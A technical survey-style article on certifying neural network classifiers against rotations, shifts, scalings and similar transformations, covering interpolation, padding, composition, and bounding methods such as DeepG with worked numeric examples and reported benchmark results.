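# Certified robustness of learned models to rotations, scalings, time warps and other structured transformations

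## What it means to certify a model against a transformation

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. It is usually a neural network whose weights are learned from labelled pictures. Such a network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after a slight turn or shift. Work on certified robustness to transformations aims to prove that this cannot happen for a given input and a given set of changes, such as every rotation up to 10 degrees. Much of the demand comes from aviation and driving, where cameras are always moving slightly. The same question arises for time series, where the change may be a stretch of the time axis.

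*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical result for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 74 of the first 100 test images. For 65 of these, a program proved that the label stays correct under every rotation between −10 and +10 degrees. It found no proof for the other nine. The network may mislabel some of them at some angle in that range, while for others a proof may exist that the program failed to find.

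### Why testing many angles is not a proof

Testing a model at sampled angles is much easier than certifying it over a whole range of rotations, but it proves robustness only at the angles tested. If each picture is turned from −10 to +10 degrees in steps of 0.1, correct labels establish robustness at 201 angles, while the range contains uncountably many. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a finite family of transformations, where checking every case is a proof. If the only allowed changes are shifts by whole pixels, up to six in each direction, there are 169 versions of each picture to check.

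Gaps between the tested angles matter more because a network's mistakes don't come in broad, connected ranges. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) plotted the angles at which classifiers failed on individual photographs and found them scattered, with correct answers in between. Correct answers at two neighbouring angles therefore don't guarantee a correct answer at the angle halfway between them.

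Bounding the pixel values is also difficult, even before a network is involved. Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of a handwritten digit as the image rotates through 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, its brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The straight line that fits most closely beneath these five points is 1.07 − 0.90θ, where θ is the angle. This line is not a lower bound over the whole range, because at angle zero it equals 1.07 and no pixel is brighter than 1. Somewhere in the range it exceeds the true brightness by at least 0.08, so a proof that used it as a lower bound would start from a false premise.

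### The terms

Write x for the original picture. A *transformation family* is a set of changes indexed by a few numbers, the *transformation parameters*. Here there is one parameter, the angle θ, and it runs from −10 to 10 degrees. Write g(x, θ) for the picture after a turn by θ. This includes *interpolation*, the rule that gives a value to a grid point when the rotation maps it between the original pixels. The classifier f computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest. If c is the correct class, a *certificate* for x is a proof that

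f_c(g(x, θ)) > f_i(g(x, θ)) for every other class i and every θ from −10° to 10°.

Such a certificate covers only x and the images that the family of transformations produces from x. Each new photograph needs its own certificate.

A method is *sound* if it never certifies a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A certificate is worth having only if the method is sound, and many practical methods give up completeness to keep soundness with a manageable amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that shows the effect of this tradeoff. Their program split the range from −30 to 30 degrees into 6-degree pieces, treated each piece separately, and certified 86 of 100 digits. With 1-degree pieces, it certified 98, which was every digit the network had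 classified correctly. The network and the property were the same in both runs, so the 12 additional digits had been robust all along, but the coarser run could not prove it. A failure to certify an input therefore doesn't show that the input is vulnerable.

A *deterministic certificate* always holds, provided its assumptions and implementation are correct. A *probabilistic certificate* rests on random samples and may be wrong with a small stated probability, such as one in a thousand. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) call probabilistic certificates inherently unsound and doubt that they are good enough for autonomous driving. Probabilistic certificates are unsound in the sense that they can be wrong even when their assumptions and implementation are correct. Whether the doubt is fair depends on how small the stated probability is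 and how much one trusts the software behind the deterministic alternative.

Nearly every experiment reports two percentages. *Clean accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly without any transformation, 74% in the CIFAR-10 case. *Certified accuracy* is the share that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies over the whole range, 65% in the same case. Because correctness is required, a classifier that answers "cat" to every input has a certified accuracy of only 10% on ten equally common classes, even though rotation never changes its answer. If the method is sound, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains after an attack, which searches for angles that cause errors. Attacks therefore also help measure how close the certified figure is to the true one.

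### Balls of small pixel changes

Most earlier work on certification dealt with changes that stay within a ball around a picture x. The *l-infinity ball* of radius ε contains every picture in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. The *l2 ball* instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Both suit noise, and both are easy for a verification program to handle because a ball is a convex shape with a short formula. Yang and colleagues point out that the rotated copies of a picture form a region with no such formula. Certifying a ball large enough to contain all the rotated or shifted copies would cover them too.

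A small calculation shows why this fails. Suppose a black image of 28 by 28 pixels has a white vertical bar in the middle, two pixels wide and 20 tall, like a crude digit 1. Moving the bar one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels from white to black and 20 others from black to white. Erasing the bar instead changes 40 pixels from white to black. The distances from the original image are listed below, with a faint overall change for comparison.

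| Change to the picture | l-infinity distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| The bar moves by one pixel | 1 | √40, about 6.3 |
| The bar disappears | 1 | √40, about 6.3 |

In both norms, the blank picture and the shifted one are equally far from the original. Any ball around the original that contains the shifted picture also contains the blank one, so certifying that ball would require proving that the classifier labels a blank picture "1". The l-infinity case is worse because a ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label could be certified.

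Photographs have softer edges than this bar, so the distances are smaller. But ignoring the border, the l-infinity distance between a picture and its one-pixel sideways shift equals the largest difference in brightness between any two horizontally adjacent pixels, so one sharp edge is enough to make it large. At a radius of 0.5, no classifier can be correct throughout both the ball around a cat and the ball around a dog, because both contain the uniform mid-grey image, which lies within 0.5 of every picture. Work on CIFAR-10 commonly uses a radius of 8/255, about 0.03.

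A ball is a poor fit for rotations because it lets each pixel vary independently, whereas a rotation changes them all together. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its rotated copies trace a single curve through a 3,072-dimensional space, while the ball extends in every dimension. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, conclude that a ball big enough to contain the transformed images gives bounds too loose to prove anything about the network. The verifier therefore has to describe the curve itself, which bends sharply. For this reason, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, consider geometric robustness intrinsically much harder to verify than robustness within a ball.

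### How networks fail on simple transformations

Certification is worth the effort because rotations and shifts can make networks fail. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard first observed this in 2015. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) then tested networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its algorithm, ManiFool, searches among transformed versions of a picture, moving step by step in the direction that most lowers the score of the correct class, until the label changes. The transformations it found were small and sometimes imperceptible. In one example, the label changed from horse to basset hound after a change that a person would not notice. Within a given type of network, deeper versions withstood larger transformations but were not immune.

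Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image, with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

| Standard network for | Accuracy, untouched | One random transformation | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
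| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

The 30-degree range is generous, three times the range in the opening case, and the worst-case column assumes that someone or something picks the worst combination. But even a single transformation drawn at random, as in the middle column, lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 30 points. Shifts also push parts of the picture out of the frame, but this does not explain the worst-case result. When the researchers put a black margin around each CIFAR-10 picture so that nothing was lost, worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6%.

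The usual remedy is to train on randomly rotated and shifted copies. This raised worst-case accuracy to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes did not reliably help. An MNIST network trained to be robust within an l-infinity ball fell to 1.2% on the same grid, far below the ordinary network's 26%. Its CIFAR-10 counterpart reached 6%, slightly better than the ordinary network. So a ball that contains the shifts is too large to certify, and robustness within a certifiable ball is a poor predictor of accuracy under a shift.

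Later networks still have this problem. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that moving a pattern by a single pixel can drastically change a convolutional network's output. This was surprising because many people assumed that the design of such networks made them insensitive to position. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight change in camera orientation and found that a one-pixel shift significantly altered the internal representation of about 40% of test images in leading models of the time. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested a vision transformer, the type of network that has largely replaced convolutional ones, on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. Because they tested every shift in this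 finite family, 70.9% is the exact worst-case accuracy for those images.

Models that answer questions about pictures behave in much the same way. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, but Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, got about 17% with a small model from the newer Qwen3-VL family and found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. These percentages come from cyclic shifts, in which a strip pushed out on one side comes back in on the other, which doesn't happen when a real camera moves. A changed answer is also not always a new mistake. In the Qwen3-VL test, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and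 618 wrong answers right.

All of these are results of testing, and a test that finds no bad angle doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers have two main ways to prove it. One is to enclose every transformed version of the input in a simpler set and bound the network's output over that set, as Balunović and colleagues did with DeepG. The other is to run the network on many randomly transformed copies of the input and take the most common label. From the margin of this vote, they calculate a transformation size up to which the winning label is guaranteed not to change. Engstrom and colleagues had already tried such a vote as a defence, but without a guarantee.

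## Stating the property to be certified

A claim that a picture keeps its label under every rotation up to 10 degrees is ambiguous unless it specifies how the rotated picture is computed. Rotation moves most pixels to places between the grid points, pushes some of the picture out of the frame and leaves empty corners, so the network's input depends on the rules for filling in missing values as well as on the angle. Two programs with different rules make different pictures from the same photograph and angle, and a proof about one program's pictures doesn't apply to the other's.

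### The value of a transformed pixel

A program that turns a picture works backwards. If it moved each original pixel to its new position, some grid points would get no value and others several. Instead it goes through the grid points of the new picture one at a time and finds the point of the original that the transformation carries there. Write T_κ for the movement of the plane with parameter κ, and I_x for the rule that reads a brightness from picture x at any point, on the grid or off it. The transformed picture g(x, κ) then has at position (u, v) the value

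I_x(T_κ⁻¹(u, v)),

where u counts pixels to the right of the image centre and v counts pixels upwards. The point T_κ⁻¹(u, v) is the source point. Cohen and colleagues list it for four common transformations:

| Transformation | Parameter | Source point for the new pixel (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ, anticlockwise | (u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ) |
| Scaling | factor λ | (u/λ, v/λ) |
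| Shearing | slant m | (u − m·v, v) |
| Translation | a to the right, b upwards | (u − a, v − b) |

The usual reading rule is *bilinear interpolation*. It takes a weighted average of the original pixels x(k, l):

I_x(u, v) = Σ x(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|).

Only the four pixels at the corners of the grid square around the source point can have a weight above zero. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees and the new pixel lies 10 to the right of the centre and 4 above it. Its source point is (10.54, 2.20). The pixels at (10, 2), (11, 2), (10, 3) and (11, 3) get weights of about 0.36, 0.43, 0.09 and 0.11. If their brightnesses are 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, the new pixel has brightness 0.50. As the angle grows, the source point moves along an arc from one grid square into the next. The brightness stays continuous at each crossing, but its slope can change abruptly, which makes the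 brightness hard to bound.

Small conventions also affect which transformed inputs belong to the family. Cohen and colleagues give one of their scaling ranges as −2 to 2. This is presumably a percentage change, with the factor λ running from 0.98 to 1.02, because λ itself can't pass through zero. Their rotation formula puts the centre of an image n pixels wide at n/2, half a pixel away from the middle of the grid, whereas Yang and colleagues use the exact middle. At 10 degrees, the resulting images differ by a shift of about 0.12 pixels, which will rarely change a label.

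### Where the range comes from

Most published ranges are conventions, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees either way for handwritten digits and 10 degrees for CIFAR-10. Later papers copy them to compare results, and nobody derived them from the movements of a particular camera.

Even a range in physical units can depend on a guess. Durand and colleagues study yaw, in which the camera turns left or right. A yaw of ψ moves the centre of the picture by f·tan ψ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so the effect of a given angle depends on the focal length. They estimated focal lengths to give reasonable angles of similar size across their datasets. With twice the focal length, the same 2.5 degrees would move the picture twice as far. Their ranges also start at zero, so "up to 2.5 degrees" covers turns in only one direction. For a deployed system, the range should come from its *operating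 conditions*, the situations it was designed for. For example, it could come from measurements of how far a mounted camera can tilt.

### Interpolation and padding

The nearest-neighbour rule, an alternative to bilinear interpolation, copies the original pixel closest to the source point. A range of angles then yields only finitely many different pictures, so a program can check them all. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, cite earlier work by Pei and colleagues that did this for ImageNet pictures rotated by up to 2 degrees either way, taking 714 seconds per picture. Such a result is exact for nearest-neighbour pictures, but it doesn't cover the bilinear pictures at the same angles.

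*Padding* is the rule for assigning values to source points outside the original image. The bilinear sum above includes only pixels that exist, so a point well outside the frame gets the value 0, which is black. Yang and colleagues also use black by default, although their method accepts other rules. Black padding does little harm to images of handwritten digits on a black background, but it adds dark wedges to photographs.

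Durand and colleagues measured what padding alone does to the certified share. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images, kept everything else fixed and changed only the filling of the missing border:

| Filling of the missing border | Certified, yaw 0 to 2.5° | Certified, yaw 0 to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Nearest edge pixel, repeated | 42% | 8% |
| Picture mirrored at the edge | 42% | 9% |
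| Opposite side wrapped round | 35% | 7% |

Filling the gap by mirroring the picture instead of adding black let the method certify eight more images in a hundred. Durand and colleagues attribute the difference to stark borders, which make the pictures unlike the training data. Wrapping did hardly better than black, which fits this explanation, because it fills the gap with real image content but leaves a seam where the two sides meet. But a hard edge that sweeps across a pixel also makes that pixel's brightness vary widely, which loosens the bounds, so the verifier may have failed on images that were in fact robust. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. At 5 degrees, padding hardly matters because the method certifies so few images under any padding rule.

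The higher figure is not necessarily the more realistic one, because new scenery comes into view when a real camera turns, whereas every padding rule fills the missing strip with made-up pixels.

Some systems avoid the problem by blacking out everything outside a central disc, before and after any rotation. When Fischer and colleagues added such a mask to DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, the number of certified images out of 100 fell from 65 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and rose from 86 to 87 on MNIST.

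### The order of combined transformations

A family of transformations may combine several changes. Yang and colleagues combine scaling, rotation and shearing into a single transformation of the plane and interpolate once at the end. A program that stores the image after each step interpolates three times, blurring it slightly each time.

The order of transformations can matter even without interpolation. If one program shifts a picture by 5 pixels and then rotates it by 10 degrees about the centre, and another rotates first, every point ends up 0.87 pixels away from its position in the other picture.

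The same goes for brightness and contrast. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* multiplies each interpolated value by a contrast factor and then adds a brightness constant. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adds the constant first. With a factor of 1.2 and a constant of 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.70 under the first rule and 0.72 under the second. Yang and colleagues also multiply first, but then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. With the same factor and constant, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1 instead of 1.18. Every brighter pixel also becomes 1, so the differences between these pixels are permanently lost.

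### What has to stay the same

Certified accuracy requires the predicted label to be correct throughout the range of transformations. Li and colleagues state a weaker property, that the predicted label doesn't change, which a misclassified picture can also satisfy.

Both properties assume that the right label stays the same over the whole range, and whoever chooses the family of transformations must make sure that it does. Fischer and colleagues certified MNIST digits against rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction, and the median certified range was the full 180 degrees. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a proof that the model still outputs "6" can be sound and yet describe behaviour that nobody wants.

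Some networks output a number, such as a steering angle, so there is no single correct answer to preserve. For these networks, Yang and colleagues certify an interval that contains every possible output across the parameter range. If the range is split into three pieces whose outputs lie within [1.0, 1.4], [0.8, 1.2] and [1.1, 1.9], the certified interval is [0.8, 1.9]. Someone must still decide whether an interval that wide is acceptable.

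### A transformation and its reverse

It is natural to assume that turning a picture by 10 degrees and then back restores it. With interpolation it doesn't. The effect already appears in a row of five pixels that shifts by half a pixel:

| Step | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Half a pixel back to the left | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

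Each shift replaces every pixel with a weighted average of two neighbouring pixels, and the shift back averages again instead of undoing the first average. For a shift by a fraction s of a pixel, the bright pixel comes back with the value (1 − s)² + s², which is 0.82 for a tenth of a pixel. A half-pixel shift turns a long row of alternating 0s and 1s into uniform 0.5, and does the same to the row with 0s and 1s exchanged, so the original row cannot be recovered from the result.

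Rotation behaves the same way. Suppose a black picture has one white pixel immediately to the right of the centre. Rotating the picture by 10 degrees reduces the value at that position to 0.81. Rotating it back reduces the value further, to 0.69, and the rest of the light has spread into the surrounding pixels.

The missing property is *composition*, which requires that a transformation by γ followed by one by β equals a single transformation by γ + β. Li and colleagues illustrate its failure with a photograph that looks slightly different after two turns of 15 degrees than after one turn of 30. The size of the discrepancy depends on the interpolation rule. Fischer and colleagues measured it for rotations of CIFAR-10 images, after masking the corners and blurring the pictures. The largest discrepancy in the l2 norm was 0.51 with bilinear interpolation and 0.88 with bicubic, which is smoother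 and uses more neighbouring pixels.

Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, but both black and mirrored padding can still break composition. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for black padding but treat mirrored padding as safe. With mirrored padding, shifting a row of pixels a, b, c, d one pixel to the right gives b, a, b, c. Shifting it back gives a, b, c, b, so d is lost. Cyclic shifts by whole pixels do compose, because no pixels leave the image.

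### A known image or a received input

Robustness to rotation can mean two different properties. The first concerns a known image x, and it holds if the model assigns the same label to every rotated copy of x. The second concerns a *received input*. A deployed model receives an image x′ that may already be a rotated copy of some x, and neither x nor the angle is available. The property holds if the model gives x′ the same label as it would have given x.

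For norm balls, one method answers both questions:

1. An attacker changes x by less than r, which produces x′.
2. Distance is symmetric, so x lies within r of x′.
3. The defender proves that the label is constant on the ball of radius r around x′.
4. That ball contains x, so x and x′ have the same label.

The defender never needs to see x. Fischer and colleagues show where the same argument fails for interpolated rotations:

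1. An attacker rotates x by an unknown angle γ of at most r degrees, which produces x′.
2. The defender proves that the label is constant over all rotations of x′ by up to r degrees.
3. This proof covers x only if some rotation of x′ equals x. The obvious candidate is the rotation by −γ.
4. Because of interpolation, that rotation gives a blurred relative of x and not x itself. In general the certified set doesn't contain x, and the proof establishes nothing about its label.

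In the five-pixel example, suppose the model receives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Every interpolated shift of this row averages its values, so no pixel can exceed 0.5. The original row contains a pixel of 1, so a defender could certify every shift of the received row without covering the original.

Exact composition would not always be enough either, because the family must also contain the reverse of each change. Li and colleagues prove that Gaussian blurs compose exactly. If the parameter is the square of the blur's radius, the parameters of two successive blurs add up. But no blur sharpens a picture, so certifying all further blurs of a blurred photograph leaves out the sharp original. A one-sided range has the same problem, since a proof for yaws from 0 to 2.5 degrees doesn't include the turn back. Changes in the volume of a recording compose exactly and have exact reverses in theory, but storage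 can make them irreversible. When Fischer and colleagues altered the volume of 100 recordings, some became so loud that the 16-bit format irrecoverably cut off their peaks.

Composition matters even for known images if the classifier transforms its input, as a *smoothed classifier* does when it votes over random rotations. If a picture has already been rotated, the classifier rotates it again and votes over twice-interpolated pictures that don't appear in the vote on the original. For 30 CIFAR-10 images, Fischer and colleagues calculated the angle up to which the label would be safe if rotations composed, then tried rotations within that angle. They found one that changed the label for 14 of the images. With a mask over the corners, the number fell to 10. When they added the two angles first and interpolated only once, it fell to zero, which suggests that the double interpolation caused the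 failures.

To certify a received input, a method has to cover every original that could have produced it. Fischer and colleagues give a method that does this for small images. Most published certificates apply only to known images. If an original has such a certificate, the model labels all its rotated copies within the range correctly, but whoever receives a copy can't tell whether its original could be certified. For a deployed system, the certified share of a test set estimates how often the original could be certified, provided that the originals in use resemble the test images.

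### A checklist for published certificates

These questions apply to any published certificate. The answers on the right are for the rotation certificates of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

| Question | Answer for the CIFAR-10 result |
|---|---|
| Which family, in what units and about which centre? | Rotation in degrees; the printed formula puts the centre half a pixel off the middle |
| What range, and who chose it? | −10 to 10 degrees, a benchmark convention |
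| Which interpolation rule? | Bilinear |
| Which padding? | Black, which follows from the formula |
| In what order do changes apply, and how many interpolations are there? | One rotation, one interpolation |
| What must hold of the output? | The correct class has the highest score |
| Does the proof start from a known image or a received input? | A known test image |
| Does it cover the bare network, or also masks, blurs and votes? | The bare network |
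| Is it deterministic or probabilistic? | Deterministic |
| How many inputs, and which ones? | The first 100 test images |

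## Bounding every transformed image

A *verifier*, software that bounds a network's output over a set of inputs, can handle sets with flat sides, such as boxes, but not the curve that a rotating picture traces. Certification programs therefore replace the curve with a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains every transformed picture and usually some extras. If the network labels everything in the relaxation correctly, it labels every transformed picture correctly too. If it mislabels something, the result is inconclusive, because the mislabelled picture may be one of the extras. A relaxation with fewer extras lets the verifier certify more images.

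The methods below build the relaxation one pixel at a time. Once the original picture is fixed, the value of a pixel depends only on the transformation parameter, and the method encloses that function between a lower and an upper bound. One pixel is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose it has brightness 0.2, its left neighbour has 0.8, and the next pixel to the left has 0.4. If the picture shifts to the right by v pixels, with v between 0 and 2, bilinear interpolation gives the pixel the value

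p(v) = 0.2 + 0.6v for v up to 1, and 0.8 − 0.4(v − 1) for v from 1 to 2.

The brightness climbs from 0.2 to a peak of 0.8 and then falls to 0.4.

### Plain intervals

The simplest relaxation keeps only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, here 0.2 and 0.8. It is a box containing every image whose pixels all lie within their intervals.

A box, like a ball of small pixel changes, ignores how the pixels vary together. Suppose that, as v goes from 0 to 1, the first pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while a second falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Their sum is 1 at every shift, but the intervals alone allow anything from 0.4 to 1.6. Each layer of a network computes many such weighted sums, so the slack soon exceeds the margin between the classes. Bounds that are linear functions of v preserve the relationship between the pixels, because 0.2 + 0.6v and 0.8 − 0.6v add to 1 for every v.

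Balunović and colleagues compared intervals with DeepG, their method based on linear bounds, using the same verifier and roughly the same computing time for both. The percentages count only images that the network classified correctly before any transformation. For MNIST digits and rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, intervals certified 7.1% and DeepG 87.8%. For shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, the figures were 0% and 77%. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, they were 28.4% and 87.8%. An attack with 100 random angles per image succeeded on 10.8% of the images in the CIFAR-10 test, so no sound method could have certified more than 89.2% there.

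### One operation at a time

A program can bound a pixel's value by bounding each step of the transformation's formula in turn: the sine and cosine of the angle, the source point, the interpolation weights and the weighted sum. Each step starts from the loose bounds of the previous one, so the errors build up. Suppose a source point lies a fraction s of the way from one pixel to another, and both have brightness 0.6. Interpolation gives (1 − s)·0.6 + s·0.6, which is 0.6 for any s. But if s can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives each product the range from 0 to 0.6 and the sum the range from 0 to 1.2.

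*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) turned the step-by-step approach into a general tool called Semantify-NN, which writes the transformation as extra network layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the transformation parameter as input, and the image becomes part of the weights. A verifier built for small pixel changes can then certify a small range of the parameter.

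This works well for transformations made of operations that networks already contain. The most common is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A change of contrast c and brightness b, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z = (1 + c)x + b. In the earlier clipping example, z is 1.18 and the result is 1.18 − 0.18 = 1. A change of hue is also a sum of ReLUs. On a colour wheel six units long, the certified hue change for one CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.003 with plain pixel intervals and 0.35 with the extra layers. Splitting the range into pieces raised the average to 0.97. The smallest hue change at which a grid search found a different label averaged 1.46.

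Rotation is much harder. An original pixel's weight in a given new pixel is zero at most angles, but within a narrow range it can rise as high as 1 and fall back. A straight line fits such a spike badly. In a single pass, the certified angle averaged 0.63 degrees for an MNIST network and 0.008 degrees for a CIFAR-10 network. Mohapatra and colleagues found that good results would require splitting the range into about 40,000 pieces. To avoid most of that computation, they computed the ranges of values inside the network for each piece, merged them, and built one set of linear bounds for all the pieces together. With 100 pieces inside every half-degree step, the averages rose to 46.2 and 10.7 degrees. The grid search first found misclassified rotations at 51.4 and 30.8 degrees.

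These angles are not comparable with the other rotation results here. Semantify-NN's interpolation weights depend on the straight-line distance to each original pixel, so its rotated images differ from images produced by bilinear interpolation. Its experiments also tested each image against one randomly chosen wrong class instead of every wrong class.

Balunović and colleagues also tried the step-by-step approach with linear bounds in place of intervals. They designed bounds for each addition and multiplication in the formula and compared the result with a single linear bound on the whole transformation:

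| Transformation | Certified with intervals | Linear bounds on each operation | One linear bound on the whole (DeepG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to a quarter of a pixel | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling of up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing of up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Linear bounds alone are therefore not enough. Most of the gain comes from approximating once instead of at every step.

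### DeepG's three steps

DeepG treats everything between the parameter and the pixel value as one function and fits lines to it directly.

It first computes the true pixel value at several sampled parameters. It then finds the upper line, which lies on or above every sample and has the smallest average gap to them. This is a *linear program*, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle it exactly. In the example, samples at shifts of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The best upper line is 0.45 + 0.1v, which touches the samples at 0.5 and 1.5. The best lower line is 0.2 + 0.1v, which touches the samples at 0 and 2.

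The upper line is not yet an upper bound. At v = 1 it gives 0.55, but the pixel's brightness is 0.8, which is 0.25 higher. No sample was close enough to the peak to reveal this.

The next step is to bound how fast the excess can change between the points where the program checks it. This excess, called the *residual*, is r(v) = p(v) − (0.45 + 0.1v). It rises with slope 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 up to v = 1 and then falls with slope −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5. Its *Lipschitz constant*, a bound on how fast a function can change, is therefore 0.5. For a real rotation the slope has no such simple form, so DeepG bounds it by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative. An overestimate only loosens the result.

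The last step is the correction. The program cuts the range into intervals and evaluates the residual at the centre of each. In an interval of width w, the residual can exceed its value at the centre by at most 0.5 · w/2. The largest total over all the intervals is a safe amount by which to raise the line:

| Number of intervals | Largest residual at a centre | Allowance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
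| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

All these corrections are sound, and 0.25 is the smallest sound correction. Two or four intervals give exactly 0.25 because the peak falls on a boundary between two intervals and the residual climbs towards it at the maximum permitted rate. With three, the peak is at the centre of an interval, where no allowance is needed, but the program adds one anyway because it can't detect this. For any odd number N, the correction is 0.25 + 0.5/N, so the excess over 0.25 shrinks as N grows. After a correction of 0.25, the upper bound is 0.70 + 0.1v. The lower line needs no correction because the curve never goes below it.

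DeepG chooses its intervals as it goes, repeatedly subdividing the one where the residual could be largest until the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance ε. For the handwritten-digit pixel described earlier, with the faulty lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ, the search found a largest violation of 0.08. Adding the tolerance of 0.02, Balunović and colleagues lowered the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90θ, which is a true lower bound.

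Although DeepG samples at random, its certificates are deterministic. Unlucky samples produce a worse line and a larger correction, but not a false bound. Balunović and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the average gap comes within about ε of the best that any single line can achieve. They also measured how quickly this happens, for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%:

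| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the bounds | Certified | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

A sloppy correction costs a great deal, but beyond a tolerance of 0.01 nearly forty times the computation buys less than two percentage points.

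### Several lines on each side

In the example, more sampling cannot improve on the line 0.70 + 0.1v. Any upper bound must be at least 0.8 at v = 1, the midpoint of the range from 0 to 2, and a straight line's average height over a range equals its height at the midpoint. The area between the two bounds is 1.0, compared with 1.2 for plain intervals, while the true curve has no area.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* therefore allows several lines on each side, with the lowest upper line and the highest lower line at each v serving as the bounds. With the two upper lines 0.2 + 0.6v and 1.2 − 0.4v, the upper bound follows the example curve exactly and the area between the bounds falls to 0.5. The lower bound stays at 0.2 + 0.1v, because the highest of several lines can only bend upwards and so can't follow a curve that peaks in the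 middle. The region between the bounds is now the *convex hull* of the curve, the smallest set without dents that contains it, and more lines can't shrink it.

The method finds the lines by dividing the range at one point and solving a linear program for each part. Each line minimises the average gap over its own part but must bound the samples from the whole range. A correction like DeepG's then makes the bounds sound. The experiments used at most two lines per side. For rotation, the advantage of two lines over one grew with the angle up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it was greatest at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined, because a pixel curve with many peaks forces the two lines to be nearly parallel.

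The researchers tested the effect on certification with 50 MNIST images and VENUS, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. For a convolutional network and rotations of 10 degrees, using two lines instead of one raised the certified share from 20% to 48%. For small shifts, the share rose from 0% to 32%. The average time for the rotations fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, even though each problem had more constraints, because tighter bounds let the solver finish sooner. For a two-layer network and rotations of 5 degrees, where pixel curves are nearly straight, the share rose only from 26% to 28%.

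VENUS is complete only for the relaxation it receives, so it can report a counterexample that no rotation produces. In the two-layer results, it certified 26% of the 50 images with single lines and found counterexamples for the other 74%. With two lines, the shares were 28% and 72%. If both sets of bounds are sound, the single-line counterexample for one image was in the looser relaxation but could not come from any rotation.

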